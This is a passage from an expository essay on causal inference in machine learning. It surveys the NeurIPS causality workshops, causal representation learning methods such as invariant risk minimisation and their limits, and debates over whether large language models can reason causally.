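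With severity as the only characteristic, this is a roundabout way of adjusting for it. Machine learning helps when there are hundreds of characteristics and nobody knows the shape of the relationships. The estimate's error can shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, even if each model's error shrinks only about as fast as 1/n^(1/4), because the two models' errors affect the estimate mainly through their product. But the analyst still has to assume that the measured characteristics include all the confounders. The method doesn't require a causal graph, and its users often didn't draw one.

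The invited speakers included Guido Imbens, an economist known for his work on potential outcomes, who shared a Nobel prize in 2021. Pearl was not among them. NeurIPS lists his lecture as *Contributed Talk 4* (2017), which means he had submitted an abstract.

### What the papers were about

The organisers of the 2017 workshop accepted 33 abstracts. The table sorts them by subject, along with the 25 papers accepted in 2018 and the 25 in 2021. Papers from the two later years are sorted by title alone, and a few papers could have gone in another row.

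| Subject | 2017 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the effects of treatments or policies | 13 | 3 | 5 |
| Bandits and learning from logged decisions | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Learning, testing or computing with causal graphs and structural models | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Changed conditions, representations and agents | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Discrimination | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 6 | 4 | 3 |
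| Total | 33 | 25 | 25 |

In 2017, three fifths of the abstracts were in the first two rows. A typical one used records from Germany's largest health insurer to estimate how weight-loss surgery affects later medical spending. Spending on drugs and doctors fell, while hospital spending rose slightly. Other abstracts dealt with machine translation systems that learn from user feedback, or with making an economist's method fast enough for Netflix to use.

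Only one of the two abstracts on discrimination was about fairness in algorithms. In it, Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser proposed defining discrimination as an effect that travels along particular causal paths. The other, by Noah Hammarlund, used machine learning to study discrimination by people. It compared how often black and non-black heart attack patients in the United States had surgery. Adjusting for how suitable each patient was for surgery cut the measured gap by up to half, but a significant gap remained.

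None of the 83 papers was about AI safety. The nearest was probably *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2018). Suppose a program learns to drive by copying a human driver, and a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's behaviour very well in the recordings but is useless on the road. A safety researcher would recognise the problem, although the paper presented it as a robotics problem.

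### Six problems for machine learning

The 2018 workshop, "Causal Learning", had new organisers with larger ambitions. NeurIPS's *Causal Learning* lists them as Martin Arjovsky, Christina Heinze-Deml, Anna Klimovskaia, Maxime Oquab, Léon Bottou and David Lopez-Paz. They wanted to know how far causal relations could take machine learning towards artificial intelligence, and they set out six problems on the workshop's site (NeurIPS, 2018).

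1. Systems solve a statistical problem as a stand-in for the real task. Spurious correlations are often easier to learn than the task, "leading to unreliable or unfair predictions". The organisers described this as a form of confounding.
2. Systems trained on one large pool of data often fail, with full confidence, when circumstances change. Learning from several environments and keeping only the relationships that hold in all of them might help.
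3. People reason with discrete structures such as grammar, yet translation programs do better without them. Perhaps such structure helps people to form new sentences, which the organisers considered a kind of counterfactual reasoning.
4. Agents change the world as well as observing it, and may need causal knowledge to learn efficiently.
5. People quickly recombine simple skills to solve new tasks. Causal models also consist of parts that one can recombine.
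6. People turn raw experience into a causal model of the world, good enough to imagine what they could do with an unfamiliar object.

Every item presents causality as a fix for a general weakness of machine learning, and little of this is about measuring the effect of a drug or an advert. According to the first item, unfairness and unreliability also have the same cause. A program that recognises boats by the water around them and a program that judges job applicants by a correlate of their sex have both learned a convenient association instead of what matters. If that is right, robustness and fairness researchers have the same problem and could use the same tools.

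The idea is attractive but too simple, because a correlate of sex may be a genuine cause of job performance and using it could still be unfair. Nobody at the workshop seems to have taken up the invitation, since none of the accepted titles mentions fairness or discrimination. Two papers were clearly about the second problem, predicting under changed conditions, and several were about agents. Almost none addressed the third or fifth problem, so the list makes more sense as a manifesto than as a description of existing work.

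Pearl clearly influenced the organisers, who cited the "seven pillars" version of his report for the conceptual problems on the way to artificial intelligence, and again for counterfactual reasoning. But they cited other people, including Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen, for the remedy of searching across environments. They also wrote that "simply performing inference on known causal graphs" could not solve the six problems, and six of Pearl's seven tasks consist of that kind of inference. They wanted machines to learn causal structure from data, or to use causal ideas indirectly without estimating a graph.

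Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, sat on the closing panel. The invited speakers included Schölkopf, Guyon, Bareinboim and Blei, so the people behind the 2008 workshop and some of those from 2016 were now on the same programme.

### Two programmes side by side

The 2019 workshop, "Do the right thing", did not continue the shift from estimating effects to repairing machine learning that the workshops up to 2018 seem to show. Joachims and Swaminathan were organisers again, with Michele Santacatterina, Nathan Kallus, David Sontag and Angela Zhou. The invited speakers were Susan Athey, Andrea Rotnitzky, Susan Murphy, Ying-Qi Zhao and Susan Shortreed, who came from economics, statistics and biostatistics. The call for papers particularly encouraged work from those disciplines (NeurIPS, 2019).

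The workshop's stated aim had changed more than the work presented there. The workshop abstract, NeurIPS (2019), began with marketing, medicine and policy, and ended with an aim much like Pearl's, to turn causality into algorithms on the way to "human-level machine intelligence". Yet half of the 16 short talks in two recorded sessions were about estimating the effects of treatments or other interventions. One talk was about fairness. In it, recorded in NeurIPS's *Poster Spotlights* (2019), Amanda Coston discussed counterfactual risk assessments, which try to predict what would happen to a person under a given decision. In the other session, NeurIPS (2019), Jonathan Richens, who later moved into safety-related work, presented a method that uses counterfactuals to diagnose patients.

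In 2020 the emphasis returned to learning causal structure from data, which had been the interest of the 2008 workshop. NeurIPS's *Causal Discovery and Causality-Inspired Machine Learning* (2020) covered this and the use of causal ideas to make learning systems more robust, easier to interpret and able to learn from less data. Its ten organisers included Schölkopf, Bareinboim, Sara Magliacane and Peter Spirtes. They noted that researchers had barely explored the connection between causality and adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to fool a system. Most of the seven keynote speakers specialised in graphs and causal discovery, among them Clark Glymour, Aapo Hyvärinen and Janzing. Another was James Robins, an epidemiologist who had developed much of the theory for treatments given over time.

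"Why now?", held in December 2021, was the most prominent of the series. Bareinboim, Schölkopf, Bengio, Pearl and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski organised it, and Pearl gave the keynote. In NeurIPS's *Causal Inference & Machine Learning* (2021), the organisers argued that each field lacked what the other had. Machine learning systems could not exploit the stable mechanisms behind their data, and causal methods could not handle data as large and complicated as images. The organisers asked authors to classify their work by its level in Pearl's causal hierarchy.

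NeurIPS's *Causal Inference & Machine Learning* workshop (2021) listed fairness among its topics, but no accepted paper mentioned it in its title. One paper was on a closely related topic, "algorithmic recourse", which means advising people rejected by an algorithm on what they could change to get a different decision. Almost half the papers were about causal graphs and structural models, and none was about bandits or logged decisions.

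That work continued at the same NeurIPS, where researchers on sequential decisions held a separate workshop on topics including off-policy evaluation, A/B testing and treatment plans that adapt to the patient. Much of the apparent change of aim therefore came from a change of organisers. One group, around Joachims and Swaminathan, used causal inference to make better decisions from data. A second, around Schölkopf, Bareinboim and Bottou, wanted to use it to fix problems in machine learning. The two groups shared speakers, including Blei, but the second grew alongside the first without changing the first group's aim.

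### How much of the field?

The best measure of the spread would be the number of papers on causal inference in the main conference each year. Without that count, we have to rely on indirect evidence.

In 2016 "What If?" was one of 50 workshops at NeurIPS. According to *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), a comparison of leading AI conferences, the main conference then grew from 681 papers in 2017 to 1,013 in 2018 and 2,342 in 2021. The number of papers at the causal workshops fell from 33 to 25 and stayed there, but this is weak evidence about demand, because a one-day workshop only has room for so many posters.

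Tutorials reached people who would never have gone to a causal workshop. A 2016 tutorial at ICML, another large machine learning conference, taught both potential outcomes and causal graphs. At NeurIPS in 2018, Athey gave a tutorial called *Counterfactual Inference*, about measuring the size of causal effects and the uncertainty around them. In her slides, she also connected causal models with stability, transfer to new settings and fairness, arguing that many questions about discrimination depend on the difference between correlation and causation. By the end of 2018, researchers from both wings were telling the machine learning community that causality was relevant to fairness.

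The clearest sign of the subject's growth is that it got its own conference, the Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning (CLeaR), first held in Eureka, California, in April 2022. Schölkopf, Caroline Uhler and Kun Zhang edited the proceedings. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon helps create first conference on causal learning and reasoning*, the sponsors included Amazon, where Schölkopf also worked, and the topics included causal fairness.

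CLeaR was a small conference. ML Anthology's *CLeaR 2022* (2022) lists 48 papers, against 2,674 at NeurIPS that year. A page for the following year's conference, hosted by the software company causaLens, put attendance at more than 50 people in person and several hundred online. NeurIPS had 15,390 registrants in 2022, according to its fact sheet, NeurIPS (2025). One of CLeaR's area chairs, publicising the call for papers in *CLeaR 2022* (2021), jokingly warned readers of a "recondite academic topic". The conference was still publishing papers in 2025, as ML Anthology's *CLeaR 2025* (2025) shows.

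Judging by these numbers, specialists in causal inference probably made up about 2% of the field. None of the numbers measures the main programme directly, so they miss causal work that went straight to the main conference, as *Counterfactual Fairness* did in 2017. They also double-count at least one paper, on learning causal graphs from time series, which was at both "Why now?" and CLeaR. Causal inference never became one of the conference's main divisions. The 2025 NeurIPS call for papers listed it under "probabilistic methods", alongside variational inference and Gaussian processes, while reinforcement learning had its own heading.

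### Graphs or potential outcomes

Not all of that 2% was Pearl's kind of causal inference. Of the 33 abstracts in 2017, nine involved graphs, structural equations or causal paths, including Pearl's own. Most of the rest used standard potential-outcomes tools, such as matching and reweighting, or bandit methods that need neither Pearl's notation nor that of potential outcomes. The balance was similar at "Do the right thing" in 2019. Graphs and structural models were far more common at "Causal Learning" and the workshops of 2020 and 2021, though Victor Chernozhukov, an economist who helped develop double machine learning, spoke in 2021.

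Structural causal models went from a minority interest at NeurIPS in 2017 to the main language of its most visible causality workshop in 2021, while people who estimated effects kept working in the notation of potential outcomes. A researcher who learned about causality at NeurIPS in these years could have picked up either framework, depending on which sessions they attended. Because potential outcomes were also available from economics and medicine, independently of Pearl, a fairness or safety paper that uses causal graphs is better evidence of his influence than one that only mentions counterfactuals.

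Causal inference was common background at NeurIPS only in a weak sense. Most researchers didn't know and use it, and it was the subject of only around one workshop in 50 and a conference of 48 papers. But from 2016 anyone at NeurIPS who was curious about causal models could spend a day with the people who had developed them, and by 2018 some of the best-known researchers in deep learning were saying that the subject was important.

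Fairness researchers took part in these workshops. Silva organised the first, and Nabi, Shpitser and Coston presented at later ones. There is much less evidence that safety researchers did. The day before "What If?" in 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt and others held a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", and a safety researcher who had to choose between the two would probably have gone to that one. The one link to safety research in the programmes is Pedro Ortega of DeepMind, who was among the 47 members of the programme committee for "Why now?". He had already co-written an early safety paper on causal influence diagrams in 2019, so he can't have got his causal models from that workshop.

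## What is causal representation learning, and has it delivered?

Causal representation learning is the attempt to learn high-level variables, and the causal relations between them, from raw data. Pearl's methods work on variables that somebody has already chosen, such as severity, treatment and recovery in the drug example, all of which a doctor could record. Machine learning systems more often start from the pixels of a photograph or the characters of a text. A causal graph with arrows between pixels would make little sense, because the things that affect one another are the objects in front of the camera.

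In their 2021 paper, *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues called this a central problem for AI and causality. Schölkopf, who co-organised several of the NeurIPS workshops and whose group wrote an early causal paper on fairness, had been working towards causal representation learning for about a decade. He hoped for systems that could cope with distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. By late 2026 the programme had explained a good deal about why models fail under such shifts and had produced theorems about when a learner can recover causal variables, but it had achieved much less on real data.

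### Predicting forwards and backwards

The programme began with the simpler question of whether it matters for a learning algorithm if its input is the cause or the effect of what it predicts. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, called the first case causal and the second anticausal. They classed handwritten digit recognition as anticausal, because a person's decision to write a 7 produces the image, and the program infers the decision from the image.

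They assumed that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect contains no information about how common the cause is. Suppose an infection gives 90% of its victims a fever, and 10% of uninfected people have one anyway. In a clinic where one patient in ten is infected, half the feverish patients have the infection. In a second clinic, where half the patients are infected, 90% of the feverish ones have it. The mechanism, P(fever | infection), is the same in both clinics, but P(infection | fever) rises from 50% to 90%. A program that learned to diagnose infection from fever in the first clinic would do badly in the second.

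The same assumption leads to a prediction about semi-supervised learning, in which a program gets some labelled examples and many more inputs without labels. If the inputs are causes, the unlabelled ones should not help, because they only improve the program's estimate of P(X), which has nothing to do with P(Y | X). If the inputs are effects, they may help. The paper re-examined results from three earlier studies and found the expected pattern. It reported no new experiments, but the prediction was at least about ordinary machine learning and could have turned out false. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen still cited it as a success in 2022, along with similar results from language processing.

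### Mechanisms that change one at a time

In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) made the much broader claim that the hard open problems of machine learning and AI are "intrinsically related to causality". He pointed out that the field's great successes came on problems where training and test examples follow the same distribution, often because researchers had arranged the data that way. Acting on a prediction breaks this condition, as when a web shop recommends a laptop to a customer looking for a laptop rucksack, though she probably already has a laptop.

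Schölkopf credited Pearl with shaping his understanding of causality. He said the article was largely a written version of talks he had given at conferences and at laboratories, including DeepMind, that had since become interested in the subject. His talks may therefore have helped bring causal models into safety research.

The 2021 paper gives the programme's two main assumptions. Its principle of independent causal mechanisms extends the two-variable assumption of 2012 to whole systems. Any structural causal model with independent background factors lets us write the joint distribution as a product with one factor per mechanism:

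P(X_1, …, X_n) = Π_i P(X_i | direct causes of X_i).

According to the principle, changing one factor leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The first claim is the autonomy assumption that structural equations already need, and economists had discussed it since the 1940s.

The second assumption, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, is that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of these factors. Between the two clinics, only P(infection) changed. If we split the same distribution the other way, into P(fever) and P(infection | fever), both factors change. P(fever) rises from 18% to 50%, and the probability of infection among feverish patients rises from 50% to 90%. A system that had learned the causal factors would need to relearn only P(infection) and could reuse P(fever | infection).

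This hypothesis is hard to test by itself because whether a change is sparse depends on the choice of variables. Switching off a lamp changes nearly every pixel in a picture of a room but only one item in a sensible description of the room. In practice, researchers assume the hypothesis and look for variables that make observed changes sparse.

*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a training method. It considers two variables, A and B, each with N possible values, where A causes B. One model learns P(A) and P(B | A), and a second learns P(B) and P(A | B). Both fit the original data equally well. If the distribution of A then changes, the first model has to relearn only P(A), which has N − 1 free parameters, while the second has to relearn all N² − 1 of its parameters. For N = 10, that is 9 parameters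 against 99, so the first model should adapt from fewer examples, and the speed of adaptation shows whether A causes B or B causes A.

In 10,000 simulated runs, the correct model adapted faster. The gap was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples and eventually disappeared. The advantage also depends on what changes. If the mechanism P(B | A) had changed instead of P(A), the correct model would have had to relearn 90 parameters, almost as many as the other model. Bengio and colleagues used only synthetic data and said that much more work was needed, but Bengio's reputation helped bring the subject to deep learning researchers' attention. That December he gave a keynote at NeurIPS on extending deep learning from fast, intuitive tasks to deliberate reasoning.

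### Invariant risk minimisation

A system that adapts quickly still needs some examples from the new conditions. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) wanted a predictor that would work without them. Three of the four authors had helped organise the 2018 workshop "Causal Learning", and the paper develops the workshop's idea of learning from several environments.

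"Invariant Risk Minimization" uses the example of pictures of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a neural network can do well by using the ground as a cue, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows are on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass varies, which is a sign that it's unreliable. The usual practice of shuffling all the pictures together destroys this information.

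A small example from the paper has three variables, with X_1 causing Y and Y causing X_2:

- X_1 is random, with variance σ².
- Y = X_1 + noise of variance σ².
- X_2 = Y + noise of variance 1.

If we predict Y from X_1 and X_2 by least squares, the best weights are 1/(σ² + 1) on X_1 and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X_2, so they vary with the environment. They are 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when σ² = 20. If we use only X_1, the cause of Y, the best weight is 1 in every environment. This predictor is less accurate in both of these environments, but it still works if somebody sets X_2 to a million, whereas any rule that relies on X_2 fails.

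Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) applies this idea to raw inputs. Let Φ be a function that turns an input into features, w a classifier that makes predictions from those features, and R^e(w∘Φ) the average error of the two together in environment e. The aim is to minimise

Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), on condition that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment e.

The condition forces Φ to discard features whose relation to the answer varies. This problem is very hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with one that standard training methods can handle. They let Φ make the prediction itself, multiplied it by a dummy number w fixed at 1, and minimised

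Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R^e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

If the slope is zero in an environment, no small rescaling of the predictions would reduce the error there. If the slope is positive in one environment and negative in another, different classifiers would work better in the two environments, and the second term penalises this. Someone has to choose the number λ, which sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

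They tested the method on Colored MNIST, a modified version of a standard set of handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. They built the data in three steps.

1. They gave each image a label according to its digit, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that nobody can do better than 75% from the shape alone.
2. They coloured each image red or green to match its label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% of the time in the other.
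3. In the test environment, they made the colour match only 10% of the time.

A program that relies on colour will therefore be right about 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs.

| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
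| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM's accuracy came within about six percentage points of that of a program given the images without colour, even though nobody had specified that colour was the problem. In the dialogue that closes the paper, a character suggests using the same method for fairness, by treating different groups of people as environments. The best way to treat people with similar relevant features would then have to be the same for every group. Arjovsky and colleagues didn't develop this idea further, but it shows that they were still thinking about the link between robustness and fairness after the workshop.

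### Why it did not work more widely

Arjovsky and colleagues' proof covered only linear problems and required the number of environments to grow with the size of the representation. They said they could not prove a non-linear version. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, then showed that the method can fail badly. They divided the features behind an image into invariant ones, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and environmental ones, whose relation to it varies. In the linear case with unlimited data, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, it relies on environmental features, and a classifier that uses only those can have a lower training error than the right one.

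Colored MNIST is about as favourable a case as one could design, because it has two training environments and one misleading feature. The theorem does not strictly apply to it, since the problem isn't linear. Photographs have many environmental features, and few data sets come from more than a handful of environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for non-linear problems, some predictor always satisfies the IRM objective almost perfectly and looks nearly identical to the right one on the training data, yet behaves like an ordinarily trained model in any environment sufficiently different from those in training. If the misleading correlations reverse in such an environment, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof does not show that training would find this predictor, but it does mean that a good score on the objective does not guarantee that a model avoids the failure IRM was meant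 to prevent. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds experiments on variants of Colored MNIST in which the practical version of IRM fails, most clearly when colour is the reliable feature and shape the misleading one.

The most damaging comparison came from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both co-written the IRM paper. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced DomainBed, a set of tests in which a program trains on several kinds of image and then classifies a kind it has never seen, for example cartoons after photographs. They compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for this problem, training 45,900 neural networks across seven data sets. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point of accuracy on average. Earlier papers had reported larger gains, but ordinary training had improved too, through bigger networks,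 careful tuning and random changes to the training images such as cropping and recolouring.

They also looked at how researchers choose settings such as λ. Researchers can pick the settings that work best on held-out data from the training domains, on each training domain in turn when it is left out of training, or on the test domain itself. The third method is a kind of cheating, because in real use nobody has labelled data from the test domain. The selection method matters a great deal on Colored MNIST, where the figures are averages over all three choices of test environment.

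| Settings chosen on | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven, ordinary | All seven, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Left-out training domains | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM had a large advantage on the data set used to demonstrate it only when the researchers tuned it on the test domain. This makes sense, because a program that uses colour scores better than one that ignores it on data that resemble the training data. Even when tuned on the test domain, IRM averaged nearly two points below ordinary training on the other six data sets.

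DomainBed was not an ideal test of the causal idea because, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted, the domains in six of its seven data sets differ in what the images look like but probably not in how an image relates to its correct label. IRM is designed to handle changes in that relation, so it had little to fix. They also wrote that each method assumes a particular kind of invariance, which nobody can test in advance. A method could still help where its assumption is right, but users could not identify those cases beforehand.

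Even the direction of causation in the standard examples is open to dispute. In the IRM paper's closing dialogue, a character disagrees with Schölkopf about handwritten digits. People label the images after looking at them, the character argues, so the image causes the label and recognition is a causal problem. Arjovsky and colleagues took this to explain why ordinary training does so well on labelled images. Both accounts are reasonable, since one concerns the digit the writer meant and the other the label an annotator wrote down. But they lead to opposite predictions about whether extra unlabelled images should help, so a theory that depends on choosing between them gives limited guidance on a new data set.

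### When more information makes an agent worse

The brake-light problem from the 2018 workshop is better evidence that ignoring causes does harm. In the full version of *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) tested it in simple control tasks and video games. They trained pairs of identical networks to imitate an expert, and gave one network in each pair the expert's previous action as an extra input. In Pong, for instance, they printed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. In an expert's recordings, the previous action predicts the next one well, because experts tend to keep doing what they are doing.

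In Pong, the network with the extra number predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it had not trained on, but scored worse when it played. Across the tasks, networks with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. The usual check on unseen recordings cannot reveal the problem because the expert chose the actions in them. Once the network is acting, the previous action is its own, and it may keep repeating it.

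They found the same symptoms in another team's results from the realistic driving environment of the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrated driving better than one without it, but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4, and needed more than twice as many interventions. The other team had not explained this in causal terms, and the figures alone do not rule out other explanations.

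De Haan and colleagues proposed finding out by experiment which factors the expert responds to. With n factors there are 2^n possible sets of causes, or 1,024 for ten factors. They trained a single network to act on any of these sets by hiding a random selection of factors at each step. They then either let the network act on different sets and kept the one that earned the highest reward, or asked the expert what to do in situations where the sets led to different actions.

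*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that they had shown this working only in simplified environments, with a misleading factor added on purpose. Its own method deals only with copied actions, but needs no further access to the environment during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead varied the starting state of each attempt, which requires neither an expert to question nor a known causal graph. They demonstrated it on two simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. So the explanation of the problem has held up well, but the proposed fixes have mostly worked in small or specially chosen settings. They also tend to assume that the system's input is already divided into separate factors, such as a light and a pedestrian, but a camera supplies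 only pixels.

### Can a machine find the right variables?

Before 2018, many researchers hoped that a network could learn to separate such factors just by training on enough images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that this is impossible without further assumptions. Schölkopf was a co-author, and he and Locatello were later joint lead authors of the 2021 paper.

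The easiest case to picture has two independent factors, z_1 and z_2, say the size and the brightness of an object, each following a standard normal distribution. Now define

a = (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and b = (z_1 − z_2)/√2.

These mixtures are also independent and follow standard normal distributions. A model that builds images from a and b can therefore produce the same images, equally often, as one that builds them from size and brightness, so the images give no reason to prefer either description. The theorem shows that any set of independent factors with a probability density, not only normally distributed ones, has infinitely many alternative descriptions in which every new factor mixes all of the old ones.

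Real images might still have structure that a well-designed network could exploit, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers could not tell the good models from the bad ones without access to the true factors, and they found no sign that well-separated factors reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks. This last result is a problem for the wider programme, because needing fewer examples was one of the main reasons for wanting such factors.

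Variables are identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine them, apart from harmless differences such as their names or units. Data from several environments can identify variables that a single data set cannot. Suppose that in a second environment something doubles the spread of size, z_1, and leaves brightness, z_2, alone. Only size has changed, and it is still independent of brightness. But a and b have both changed, since each now has variance 2.5, and they have become correlated. If we assume, in line with the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that the environments differ by an intervention on a single variable, we can reject a and b.

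von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, proved a strong result of this kind. In its simplest form there are two hidden causal variables, and we observe only some unknown function of them, such as an image. The theorem makes the following assumptions.

- The unknown function is smooth and reversible, has no noise of its own, and is the same in every environment.
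- There is no hidden confounding between the two variables, and any causal influence shows up as a statistical dependence.
- There is one data set without interventions, and we know which one it is.
- There is one data set for each variable in which an intervention cuts that variable off from its causes and gives it a new distribution. We need not know which data set belongs to which variable.
- All the distributions are smooth and give some probability to every combination of values. The new distribution of each variable differs from the old one everywhere, in a precise sense, and the old and new mechanisms do not match each other by some special coincidence.

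Any model that satisfies these assumptions and reproduces all three distributions has the right graph and the right variables, though the variables may be in a different order and each may be rescaled separately. With more than two variables, the theorem requires two different interventions on each one, so 20 variables require 40 data sets. We must also know the number of variables and which two data sets come from interventions on the same variable.

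The result is impressive because it puts no restriction on the form of the causal equations and very little on the function that scrambles the variables. It is also far from practical use, because it assumes unlimited data and requires clean interventions on every variable before anyone knows what the variables are. The scale of each variable remains unknown, so we cannot predict the exact result of an intervention, although the strength of each causal influence can still be determined. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated systems with two variables and, in a further experiment, with three. In most cases the model with the correct graph and interventions fitted best, and it was the only one to recover the variables.

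### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to prove such theorems. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) covers hidden variables with discrete values, such as yes or no. It gives a procedure that recovers the graph as far as patterns of independence allow, so the direction of some arrows may remain unknown. The user still has to supply the number of hidden variables.

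Testing has been harder. Researchers can check whether a method has found the true variables only if they know what those variables are, and for real photographs or recordings nobody does. According to *CausalVerse* (2025), researchers therefore either use simple artificial data, where they can measure success exactly, or use real data and measure something else, such as performance on a later task. As a compromise, the paper offers realistic simulated scenes whose causes are known. A scene of a ball on a slope has 7 hidden variables, and a robotics scene has 57. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses both artificial and real data, because true causal factors are so difficult to obtain for real data.

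*Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (October 2026) reports experiments on both synthetic and real data. On synthetic data, the variables that its best method recovers have an average correlation of about 0.95 with the true ones, a clear improvement over the 0.76 and 0.47 of two earlier causal methods on the same data. On real data, the experiments measure only how well the learned variables help with forecasting, and a representation does not have to be causal to produce good forecasts.

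Biology should suit causal representation learning better than photography does, and von Kügelgen and colleagues hoped their results would be useful there, among other fields. Laboratories can disable one gene at a time, which is close to the kind of intervention the theorem requires. But disabling a gene may disturb several processes in a cell at once, and there is no agreed list of a cell's high-level variables to compare with the learned ones. A fairer test would be whether a system can predict the effects of interventions absent from its training data.

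Causal discovery, the older problem in which the variables are given, is easier to test on real systems. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results on measurements from a Causal Chamber, a computer-controlled physical apparatus whose causal relations experimenters have verified. It also does well at identifying which variable is the cause in 95 pairs of real-world variables, after training only on synthetic data. The model is given these variables, so its success doesn't help solve the problem of finding them.

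Another criticism, made in *CausalGame* (2026), is that methods for causal representation learning typically use previously collected data, so the learner cannot choose an intervention that would resolve the remaining uncertainty. The paper's benchmark instead puts agents built on large language models into games with hidden causal variables and lets them run their own experiments.

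## Has later evidence borne out the claim that machine learning needs causality?

In 2018 Pearl argued that a system that only fits the data it observes can't answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals. Large language models are a hard test of this claim because they are neural networks that learn mostly by predicting the next word of a text, which is a plain case of curve fitting. By 2023 they were answering many causal questions correctly.

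Pearl had written on social media that such models were "castles in the air". In September 2023 his co-author Mackenzie asked him about ChatGPT (*Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, 2023), and Pearl said he had tried it on a puzzle from *The Book of Why*. In the puzzle, a captain signals to two soldiers, both shoot, and the prisoner dies. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT first said that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it answered that the prisoner would still have died because the second soldier would have fired, and Pearl gave this answer an A+.

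### Why text is different

The theorem behind Pearl's argument concerns data like the table of 1,000 patients in the drug example. Suppose somebody adds a sentence to the file saying that the drug raised the recovery rate by 15 points in a randomised trial. A program can then answer a question about an intervention by repeating that sentence, without working anything out from the table. Text on the internet includes many statements like this one.

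In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues described this as a loophole in the theorem and formalised it with a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables are causal facts about some other system. One such fact is that altitude affects temperature. It is reflected in thermometer readings from mountains and valleys, and also in encyclopedias. A model trained on encyclopedias learns that the words "altitude", "affects" and "temperature" go together. This association between words is on the lowest level of the ladder of causation, but the sentence they form is about the level above.

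Zečević and colleagues conjectured that whenever language models answer causal questions correctly, they do so because of correlations of this kind in the training text, repeating causal knowledge like parrots. Their experiments suggested that the models of the time did even this poorly. The conjecture would also explain why a model can answer one causal question correctly and the next incorrectly, since what people write may be false.

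The word "parrot" is stronger than the argument supports. Zečević and colleagues treat learning from measurements as understanding and reading about the result as something less, but most people also know that smoking causes cancer only because somebody told them. They also define a model as causal with respect to a question if it answers with the right causal fact, wherever that fact came from. The criticism is strong only if the models fail on questions whose answers nobody has written down.

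Text contains more than causal claims. In the online discussion *at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind*, one participant pointed to data that records what someone knew, decided and did, and how it turned out. Such records can be much more useful than a bare table. If a doctor writes in her notes that she prescribed the drug because the case was severe, the notes include the confounder as well as the treatment and the outcome.

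Pearl made his concession about text in the 2023 interview. In *Turing Award Winner*, an episode of The Peterman Post podcast, he said that language models still do not violate the ladder, because they take in world models that human authors have already built and written down, along with those authors' biases.

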